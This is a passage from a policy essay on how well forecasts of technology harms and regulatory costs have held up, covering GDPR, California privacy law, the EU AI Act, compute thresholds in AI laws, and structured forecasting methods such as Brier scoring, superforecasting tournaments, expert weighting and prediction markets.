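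Hansen and Tickner classified both modified crops in general and the monarch butterfly case as "the jury is still out". The Scientific Alliance called their judgment on modified crops in general a knee-jerk reaction. The claim that genetically modified crops are harmful is too broad for a single verdict, but the claim about toxic pollen was specific enough to test, and researchers largely settled it within two years.

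### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to change early on, when nobody can foresee which changes will be needed. By the time the harm is clear, people have built factories, jobs and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol fits this pattern well. Once carmakers had designed engines for it and refiners had invested in making it, phasing it out took decades.

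The Late Lessons cases suggest that people often did foresee the harm. Martland, for example, had evidence about radium nine years before the 1934 limit. Ignorance may therefore have been less of an obstacle than unwillingness to act on early evidence. But this argument holds only if regulators can tell good warnings from bad ones at the time, and 13 of the 31 warnings that Mazur examined were wrong.

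Controlling a technology after it is widely used isn't always so hard. The CFC phase-out went faster than planned, and radiation limits grew stricter long after X-ray machines had become common. Collingridge recommended favouring decisions that are easy to correct over trying to forecast better. That advice suits laboratory rules, which officials can tighten or loosen. It is harder to apply to an AI model that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

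### How few of the predictions had numbers

None of the original forecasts about medical radiation, recombinant DNA or modified crops stated a probability of harm, so no one can score them for calibration. The 1934 radiation limit was a dose, not a chance of injury. There is no reliable figure for the share of forecasts that can be scored across a wider set of cases, because the review of 88 alarms puts each case in a category instead of comparing a stated probability with the outcome.

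Even the exceptions are hard to score. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling wrote of "a real possibility" that each series of bomb tests releasing ten megatons of fission products would cause 100,000 deaths. His forecast gives the size of the harm but no probability, and doctors can't tell which cancers came from fallout.

According to Hansen and Tickner, an official American study in 1975 put the chance of a nuclear accident like the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year that a reactor ran. Over 500 such years, the high estimate implies an 86 percent chance of at least one accident and the low estimate 2 percent. One accident would therefore be expected under the high estimate but very surprising under the low one. Hansen and Tickner also cite a later estimate of a 50 percent chance of another accident at least as large, but they give no period for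 it, so no one can prove it wrong.

Governments seldom go back to check their forecasts of a technology's harms. Wiener and Ribeiro, in *Environmental Regulation Going Retro*, find that American drug regulation comes closest to pairing risk assessments with later results. Since 2007 the Food and Drug Administration has been able to require manufacturers to study a drug's serious risks after it goes on sale, and it can then change the warnings on the label. These studies are possible because patients are taking the drug. A regulator that keeps a technology off the market has no users to study, and would need evidence from small trials or from countries that allowed it.

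## What data protection and AI laws assumed about costs and thresholds

The numbers in official forecasts for data protection and AI laws are mostly about cost. The European Commission predicted that its data protection law would save businesses money, but later research found mainly costs. For the EU AI Act, critics used the Commission's own study to estimate a total cost about 40 times the official figure. Compute thresholds in AI laws are also forecasts. The EU's threshold soon covered far more models than officials had in mind, and California's missed some of the most capable models of 2026.

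### The savings predicted for the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use personal data in the EU and has applied since May 2018. In its 2012 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that the law would cut businesses' administrative costs by a net €2.3 billion a year, mainly because firms would deal with one law instead of 27 national ones. But Britain's Ministry of Justice assessed the same proposal later that year and predicted a net cost to the UK of £100 million to £360 million a year. When the consultancy London Economics surveyed British businesses for the data protection regulator in 2013, 87 percent could not estimate what the proposal would cost them.

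Nobody has properly tested either forecast. The Commission reviewed the GDPR in 2020 and 2024 but gave no total to compare with the €2.3 billion. Legislators had also changed the proposal. The draft required firms with 250 or more employees to appoint a data protection officer, while the final law bases that duty on what a firm does with data.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) provides the best later evidence on direct costs, using records from a large cloud computing provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, EU firms stored 26 percent less data than comparable American firms and did 15 percent less computation. The researchers infer that the law raised the cost of using data by about 20 percent on average. This is a cost per unit, so it can't be compared directly with the Commission's total, and cloud records would not show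 savings on lawyers' fees. Still, the increase makes a net saving for the average firm hard to believe.

### Investment, market entry and concentration

A privacy law can also discourage investment and new products, costs that impact assessments usually leave out. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared European and American start-ups in the months after GDPR took effect. The number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 percent. Some investors may have moved their money from European to American start-ups. If so, the comparison counts that money twice, as a European loss and an American gain.

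Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They attribute the exit of about a third of the apps to the GDPR and find that the number of new apps entering the store fell by half. Because most apps are sold worldwide, the study has no clean comparison group of unaffected apps, and its result depends heavily on timing.

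The effect on concentration was shorter-lived. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside suppliers of technology, such as advertising and visitor statistics, more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, which benefited Google and Facebook. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising.

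These losses should not be added to compliance spending, because a developer who withdraws an app to avoid compliance costs is responding to the same costs that another developer pays. Some of the lost apps may also have used data in ways the law was meant to stop.

### California's privacy forecasts

In 2019, California's attorney general published an economic assessment of the California Consumer Privacy Act by the consultancy Berkeley Economic Advising and Research. The consultancy estimated that businesses would spend up to $55 billion on initial compliance. It assumed a cost of $50,000 for each firm with fewer than 20 employees, rising to $2 million for each firm with more than 500.

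The number of businesses covered was much less certain than the cost per business. The law applied to firms with revenue above $25 million and to smaller firms that handled data on at least 50,000 consumers, households or devices, but nobody knew how many smaller firms met that threshold. The consultants' estimates ranged from 15,643 to 570,066 covered businesses. The $55 billion figure uses the upper estimate, which implies an average of about $96,000 per business. The consultants forecast that the attorney general's detailed regulations, separate from the law itself, would cost $467 million to $16.5 billion over ten years, a range so wide that almost any result would count as accurate.

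In 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency, which now enforces the law, estimated that it covered 52,326 businesses, less than a tenth of the upper figure. At $96,000 each, those businesses would have spent about $5 billion. The true average was probably higher because the covered firms tend to be large. The original law may also have covered more businesses, because voters raised its consumer threshold from 50,000 to 100,000 before the 2024 estimate. Even so, the $55 billion figure, which newspapers quoted widely, looks far too high.

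The agency made its 2024 count while preparing rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. It forecast that the rules would cost $3.5 billion in the first year. After businesses objected, the agency narrowed the rules, for instance by counting fewer kinds of software as automated decision-making, and cut the forecast by about 64 percent. Its estimate for the automated decision rules alone fell from $834 million to $143 million. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply with those rules, so neither estimate can yet be checked against actual costs.

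### The cost study behind the EU AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal placed most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of those duties in the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*. They took a typical system that costs €170,000 to develop and priced five requirements:

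| Requirement | Cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is 17 percent of the development cost, assuming the developer does none of this work already. The Commission used a lower figure of €6,000 to €7,000 per system, or about 4 percent. It counted human oversight separately, as a yearly cost to the system's users, and assumed that careful developers would do much of the remaining work anyway.

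Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, reached a far larger total for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank often critical of technology regulation. He predicted that the law would cost €31 billion over five years, including €10.9 billion in 2025. The Commission expected an aggregate cost of €100 million to €500 million by 2025. The gap comes almost entirely from two assumptions:

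Total cost = AI investment × share that is high-risk × added cost as a share of investment

| | Mueller | With the Commission's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment in 2025 (implied by Mueller's total) | €64bn | €64bn |
| Share that is high-risk | 100% | 10% |
| Added cost | 17% | 4% |
| Total | €10.9bn | €0.26bn |

Laurer, Renda and Yeung, who helped write the study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). They pointed out that the 17 percent applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be 5 to 15 percent of the total, and only to firms that did not already meet any of the requirements. Mueller had also warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. Most of that was for a quality management system, a set of company-wide procedures that the study estimated would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up. Laurer, Renda and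 Yeung replied that many firms already have one. A firm also needs only one, however many AI systems it sells.

The reply is right about how the 17 percent should be used, but its estimate of the high-risk share now looks low. In 2023 the German institute appliedAI assessed 106 business AI systems under the draft law. It classified 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as not high-risk, and could not classify the other 40 percent. If the true share is between 18 and 58 percent, the total in the table's last column rises to between €0.46 billion and €1.5 billion. That could be several times the official forecast, though it is still far below Mueller's. The 106 systems were not a representative sample, and legislators later added an exemption for systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks.

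No one can yet check the cost per system. The main high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. That proposal was part of a package to simplify digital law, which the Commission said would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. A May 2025 proposal would exempt more firms from keeping GDPR records, saving a predicted €66 million a year. These savings are also forecasts, and they depend on how much firms now spend on the duties, which the Commission has never measured well.

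The newest American AI laws often have no official cost forecast to check. California requires a formal economic assessment for major regulations but not for bills, so SB 53, its 2025 law on advanced models, took effect without an official estimate of what developers would spend. The EU study, which predates ChatGPT, has a similar gap because legislators added the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models during negotiations, without a new impact assessment.

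### What the compute thresholds assumed

Both laws use compute thresholds. Researchers estimate the training computation of a language model with a simple formula:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, only the active ones count. Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations. If a single Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 25,000 of them would take about four months.

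President Biden introduced the 10^26 threshold in an October 2023 executive order that required developers to report on training runs above it. No publicly known model had reached it. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so its drafters evidently thought that danger also depended on the training data. President Trump has since rescinded the order, but SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold. According to the National Law Review, a developer that has trained or begun training a model above the threshold must publish a transparency report under SB 53 when it releases a new model. Developers with revenue above $500 million have further duties.

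The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The law defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Developers of such models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

Each threshold therefore rests on three predictions: that more training computation makes a model more dangerous, that serious danger starts near the chosen number, and that the number will stay roughly right. Officials also had some idea of how many models the law would cover. In December 2023 the Commission said the EU threshold would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

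Governor Newsom disputed the first prediction in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. The same year, the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between computation and risk was changing too fast for a fixed threshold to work.

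### How the thresholds have performed

The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, about 18 months after the Commission named two. Most of them can't have been among the most advanced models by then, so the EU threshold no longer identified only the models that fit the law's definition. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, gave a 90 percent chance that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the threshold by the end of 2028, and the same chance that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26 operations. Because these forecasts state probabilities, researchers will be able to score them.

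California's threshold has the opposite fault. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic's figure is comparable with the one in SB 53, which counts later training as well as the initial run. backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's figure also includes later training and that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26.

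Analysts had expected the threshold to cover more models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that only a few models exceeded it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, but that other major developers would "likely cross it soon". In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick also thought that more models could cross the threshold over time and worried that the law's scope would grow.

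Carnegie's forecast may still have been right about companies. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov notes that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the threshold. He guesses that several versions of the smaller Opus are below it. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53 but does not have to publish a transparency report for most of its new models. It can publish one voluntarily, but a less cautious company in the same position could choose not to.

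Nesov's earlier estimate shows how hard it is for outsiders to count. Nesov had assumed that an Opus model had 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, which gives 3 × 10^26 operations. After Kaplan's disclosure, Nesov revised these figures to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or roughly 7 × 10^25 operations. Both estimates were plausible, but only the first put the model above the threshold. Kaplan says that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high. If the same is true of other developers' models, Epoch's count and the forecasts built on such estimates are also too high.

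Better training methods explain much of California's problem. If they cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, then after three years a model trained with just under 10^26 operations could do what would originally have taken 2.7 × 10^27. Nesov guesses that the methods introduced in 2026 alone were worth about a factor of three. Rising spending has the opposite effect, because it pushes more models over a fixed threshold whether or not they are near the frontier. Together, the two trends can make a threshold both too narrow and too broad.

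Kaplan's statement is evidence against the second and third predictions, that danger starts near 10^26 and that this number will stay right. It is weaker evidence against the first, because among models built with the same methods, the larger ones may well still be more capable.

A model's danger also depends on more than its capability. Carnegie noted that the threshold would miss the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. To test directly whether more computation means more harm, researchers would need to know how much computation went into the models involved in real incidents, which developers rarely publish.

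### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept that computation is only a rough measure of danger, but defend it as a cheap way to decide which models deserve a closer look. In their comments for the Institute for Law & AI, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) compare the threshold to a speed limit, which is useful even though nothing changes between 65 and 66 miles an hour. A developer can estimate a model's computation before training starts, and would usually know whether it exceeded the threshold because training runs differ so much in size. Computation is also hard to disguise. Capability tests track risk more closely, but they are harder to define and require a finished or partly trained model. Arnold and Bernardo therefore recommend using computation to select models and capability tests to decide what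 happens to them.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) defends compute and cost thresholds as part of a broader argument that early AI rules should aim to produce evidence about risks. The strength of this defence depends on what the law requires of developers whose models meet the thresholds. If they only have to publish information, including a harmless model by mistake imposes little burden.

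However, a first filter needs to catch too many models rather than too few, because later testing can clear a harmless model but won't be done on a dangerous one that the filter missed. The EU's lower threshold suits this purpose better than California's. The EU also only presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risks, and the developer can argue otherwise. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. SB 53 has no equivalent way to cover a capable model that used less computation.

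Some states have proposed spending thresholds. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a New York bill that also counted training costs and reached some models that cost as little as $5 million. Michigan's House Bill 4668 set no computation threshold and covered any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Such a rule would probably cover a company like Anthropic even if all its models fell below 10^26 operations. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But much of a company's computing bill can come from serving customers, so its total spending is a poor guide to how dangerous any one model is.

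### Who can move the line

Arnold and Bernardo expected thresholds to become obsolete by default and called updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They wanted a competent body to conduct regular reviews, with a clause in the law limiting how far that body could extend the rules. The expert group that Newsom appointed after his veto agreed. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), advised legislators to provide for replacing the metric as well as changing the number.

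California settled on a weaker way to keep its AI rules up to date than it had considered. The text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027, although Arnold and Bernardo write that the final draft had no updating provision beyond an adjustment for inflation. An early version of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed that power and asked the Department of Technology for an annual report instead.

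The department can only recommend changes. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Legislature would then have to pass a bill, and ordinary California bills take effect the following January. The mismatch that Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 will therefore last until at least January 2028, unless legislators use an emergency procedure. In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold itself through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they ask for more time.

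SB 53 also gives the California Department of Technology criteria for a new definition. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A computation threshold does well on the first two but is hard for outsiders to verify unless developers publish their figures, as Nesov's revised estimate shows.

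Replacing computation thresholds with another single number might not help. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Kaplan replied that this misses what the later training adds. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but a lower score, 137 against 149. Anthropic proposes combining tests of finished models with evidence on whether they can evade monitoring and how much of the work of building new models they do.

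California may come to rely less on its computation threshold for other reasons. In November 2026, state officials recommended that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and gain the power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If legislators adopt the first recommendation as written, every AI company will have some duties, however little computation its models use.

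## How structured forecasting works and how accurate it is

Kumar and Manning's forecast of how many AI models will exceed the EU's compute threshold is unusual in technology policy because it comes with a probability and a date. In structured forecasting, forecasters give probabilities for a whole set of dated questions, an organiser combines them by a fixed rule, and everyone gets a score once the outcomes are known. In tournaments for the American intelligence agencies, the best forecasters made much smaller errors than other volunteers, and by 2026 the leading AI systems were about as accurate as professional forecasters. But most of this evidence comes from questions that resolved within months, while impact assessments usually cover effects years ahead.

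### From a question to a score

Scoring a forecast requires a question whose answer everyone will accept. "Will the new paint rule be expensive for carmakers?" has no such answer. A better question would be "By 31 December 2028, will more than half of the car factories under the rule have told EPA that they installed equipment to clean their exhaust air?" This version specifies the date, the threshold and the source of the answer. In 2004, EPA in effect answered yes to a similar question, but most plants reformulated their paint instead of installing the equipment.

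Even a precise question can become a poor test of a forecast if the measure changes. OSHA introduced new injury-recording rules in 2002, so a forecast made in 2000 of how many ergonomic injuries employers would record in 2003 would have been scored against counts made under different rules. Careful organisers therefore say in advance what they will do if the data source changes or disappears.

Forecasters then state a probability. For a quantity such as total cost, they usually give three values that they think the outcome has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. They revise these numbers when news arrives and when time passes without the event. For example, if an event has a 20 percent chance of occurring in the next four months, with the risk steady throughout, and it hasn't occurred after two months, the chance for the remaining two is about 11 percent.

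The simplest way to combine forecasts is to average them, which cancels out some individual errors. However, the average can be too close to 50 percent. If two forecasters start at 50 percent and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies moving to 70 percent, someone who had both pieces would say about 84 percent, but the average is still 70. Organisers often correct for this by "extremising", or pushing the average towards 0 or 100 percent. The correction would be a mistake if both forecasters had moved to 70 percent because of the same newspaper article.

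### Why honest forecasts earn the best scores

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, give the two usual scoring rules for yes-or-no questions. The stated probability is f, and the outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Logarithmic score = o × ln f + (1 − o) × ln(1 − f)

A forecaster's overall score is the average of their scores across questions. Lower Brier scores are better. Logarithmic scores are zero or negative, and those closer to zero are better.

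| Forecast | Brier score if the event doesn't happen | Brier score if it happens | Logarithmic score if it doesn't happen | Logarithmic score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |
| 3% | 0.0009 | 0.941 | −0.030 | −3.51 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but states f. The expected Brier score is

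p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on f, so the forecaster can only reduce the first term, which is smallest when f equals p. The logarithmic rule has the same property.

Some natural-looking scoring rules encourage forecasters to misreport their beliefs. If organisers scored the plain distance between forecast and outcome, someone who believed an event had a 30 percent chance would expect an error of 0.42 by forecasting 30 percent and only 0.30 by forecasting zero, so they would do better by pretending to be certain.

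A good Brier score takes more than calibration. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, split it into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. Variability depends only on how common the events are. If half the events in a set happen, a forecaster who always says 50 percent is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, and scores 0.25. Another forecaster says 80 percent for half of the events and 20 percent for the rest, and the events happen at those rates. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.16. An agency that gave every rule the same wide cost range could likewise be well calibrated but of little use.

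Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect score for predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive, so only comparisons between forecasters on the same questions are very informative.

### Rare events

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a major accident next year at 0.1 percent and another puts it at 3 percent. A regulator would treat these forecasts very differently, since one risk is 30 times the other. But if no accident happens, their Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.0009. The difference would hardly show in an average with ordinary questions, on which a single forecast often scores 0.1 or more.

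Forecasts of rare accidents take a long time to test. The chance of ten years without an accident is 74 percent if the yearly risk is 3 percent, and 99 percent if it is 0.1 percent. Ten accident-free years therefore favour the 0.1 percent forecast by only about 1.3 to 1. The 3 percent forecast would look clearly wrong after about 100 accident-free years, since there would be only a 5 percent chance of that happening if the forecast were correct.

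The logarithmic score separates the two forecasters much more sharply if the accident happens, at −6.91 against −3.51, but it hardly helps if there is no accident. No scoring rule can fix this, because a year without an accident is almost equally likely under both forecasts.

Organisers can instead ask about more common events, such as near misses or small accidents, and score forecasters on those. This gives results sooner, but a regulator who relies on these scores has to assume that people who predict small accidents well also predict large ones well.

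### The intelligence tournaments

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, sponsored forecasting tournaments on world politics and economics. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, beat four other university-based groups. Because the project randomly assigned its volunteers to different ways of working, its results are unusually good evidence about what improves forecasts.

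The project began its first year with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. About 1,600 stated probabilities directly, and the others traded in a prediction market. Those who stated probabilities worked alone, alone but able to see others' forecasts, or in teams of up to 25. Some of them also had about 45 minutes of training. The most effective version taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

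For the second year, the organisers put the 60 best performers, about 2 percent of the total, into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. The table gives average Brier scores for that year, grouped by when people made their forecasts. The published scores use an older scale from 0 to 2, so the table halves them.

| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
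| Alone, no training | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| In a team, no training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| In a team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Training required few resources and modestly improved accuracy. Over the four years, trained forecasters scored about 6 to 12 percent better than untrained ones. Teamwork helped more, and the superforecasters' errors were about half those of untrained people working alone.

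The superforecasters did not slip back towards the average in their second year, as they would have if they had mostly been lucky in the first. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), which analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants, also found that accuracy varied with personal traits. But the experiment can't show how much of the superforecasters' advantage came from talent, because the organisers moved all the top performers into elite teams and left none working alone for comparison. Superforecasters also put in far more effort, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams.

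Forecasters were well calibrated overall, though somewhat overconfident. When they gave a probability of 100 percent soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70 percent of the time.

Even good forecasters did badly on some questions. In September 2011, the project asked whether a deadly confrontation involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent, the historical rate, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, worse than untrained people working alone. A steady forecast of 15 percent would earn roughly the same score, and a single outcome can't show whether that forecast was unreasonable.

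For regulators, the main limitation of the tournaments is their short time horizon. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, whereas a forecast of compliance costs has to hold for several years. Even over the shorter period, untrained individuals started with scores only slightly better than 0.25, the score anyone can get on yes-or-no questions by always answering 50 percent. Costs may be steadier than world politics, but the tournaments provide no direct evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

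### Did the forecasters beat the experts?

The evidence supports only a weaker version of the claim that the top forecasters performed about 30 percent better than intelligence analysts with access to secret information. People have repeated the claim widely since a Washington Post columnist reported it in 2013.

technicalities and Misha_Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, reviewed the research behind it. The main study compared the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts with a prediction market in which intelligence analysts traded. The project's method was about 35 percent more accurate, but it drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters as well as a few dozen superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with better records and then extremised the result.

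When the project's volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Much of the 35 percent advantage therefore seems to come from how the project combined the forecasts. The analysts could also bet on subjects outside their own field, so the comparison was not a clean test of expertise.

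Few studies compare generalist forecasters with experts directly. In the best one found in a review by technicalities and Misha_Yagudin, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. In an unpublished extension of another study, the forecasters had an advantage of about 3 percent. The reviewers suggest, with only 33 percent confidence, that experts with basic training and regular practice in forecasting can match the best forecasters. If so, an environmental agency could get most of the benefit by training its own engineers and economists and scoring their forecasts.

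### Cooke's method for weighting experts

Governments often need estimates of things that nobody will observe soon, such as the effect of a pollutant over decades. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method called the classical model for such cases. Experts answer the questions of interest, plus about ten calibration questions from their own field. They don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the analyst knows them or will soon learn them.

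The analyst uses the calibration questions to decide how much weight each expert deserves:

1. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question. About nine in ten true answers should fall between the outer two values.
2. The analyst calculates how likely the expert's misses would be if the stated ranges were sound. If four answers in ten fall outside, the probability of doing that badly or worse is about 1.3 percent, so the expert gets a low accuracy score. (The full test also checks how answers fall around the median.)
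3. The analyst gives a separate score for information, which is higher when the ranges are narrower.
4. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if accuracy is below a cut-off.

Accuracy scores often differ by a factor of thousands within a panel, while information scores differ much less. An overconfident expert therefore can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges.

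*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) collected 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test at the usual 5 percent level, so an agency that relies on one consultant's best guess risks using an inaccurate forecast.

The researchers calculated the weights from 80 percent of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies on a measure that multiplies accuracy by information. They were slightly less accurate than equal weights but considerably more precise. This makes them attractive for an ordinary cost estimate, but less so if the main danger is an extreme outcome outside the estimated range.

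Asking experts for ranges improves accuracy more than weighting the experts by performance. In one exercise, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their median estimates was 533, while the median of their combined distributions was close to the true figure of 200. Across all the studies, the simple average of medians had a typical error 1.46 times that of equally weighted distributions and 1.65 times that of the best performance-weighted forecast. Weighting by performance therefore reduced the error of equally weighted distributions by only about 12 percent.

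Critics have questioned whether the weights work outside the questions used to set them. To test this, they removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and tried to predict the missing answer. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they extended the sample to 40.

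Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reply that this test is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80 percent chance of landing heads and another gives it 20 percent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts deserve equal weight, which makes their combined forecast 50 percent. If the tester removes one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32 percent chance. Removing any result shifts weight away from the expert who favoured it.

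The objection is sound, and the later results are stronger than the early ones. However, Cooke invented the method and co-authored both of the larger tests. The advantage of performance weights also varies. It is biggest when a panel contains one outstanding expert, and in one of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, performance weights did worse than equal weights at every size of training set. More importantly, all these tests use calibration questions. Usually nobody can check the forecasts the government wanted, which is why it asked experts.

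### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Traders who think the probability is above 30 percent have a reason to buy a contract priced at 30 cents, and those who think it is lower have a reason to sell. The price therefore serves as a combined forecast that updates continuously.

A market price can be hard to beat. ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasters, takes some of its questions from prediction markets and shows the forecasters the current price. According to *The copier line*, a critique published in August 2026, 442 of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and none demonstrably beat it.

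The main dispute is whether prediction markets do better than well-combined surveys. In the intelligence tournaments, the best survey method beat the analysts' market, and technicalities and Misha_Yagudin conclude that surveys generally do better when trading is thin. Supporters of markets can reply that the markets in these studies were small. Lee and colleagues note that Polymarket, where people bet real money, predicted the 2024 American presidential election more accurately than expert analysts did. But that was a single election with enormous public interest. A market on how many pulp mills will install new filters would attract few traders, and some of the best-informed traders would work for the mills.

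Markets are also badly suited to small, distant risks. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an accident happens in the next year costs 3 cents, and a trader is sure the true probability is 0.1 percent. To profit from the error, the trader must put up 97 cents for a year to gain 3, a return of about 3 percent. If a savings account pays 4 percent and the market pays no interest, nobody has a reason to correct the price, and it could stay at 3 cents even if every trader thought the risk was far lower.

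### Machine forecasters

Early claims that AI could match the best human forecasters were unreliable. Lee and colleagues describe studies that used too few questions, and others that tested models on events covered in their training data. In some cases the model's web searches returned articles written after the outcome was known.

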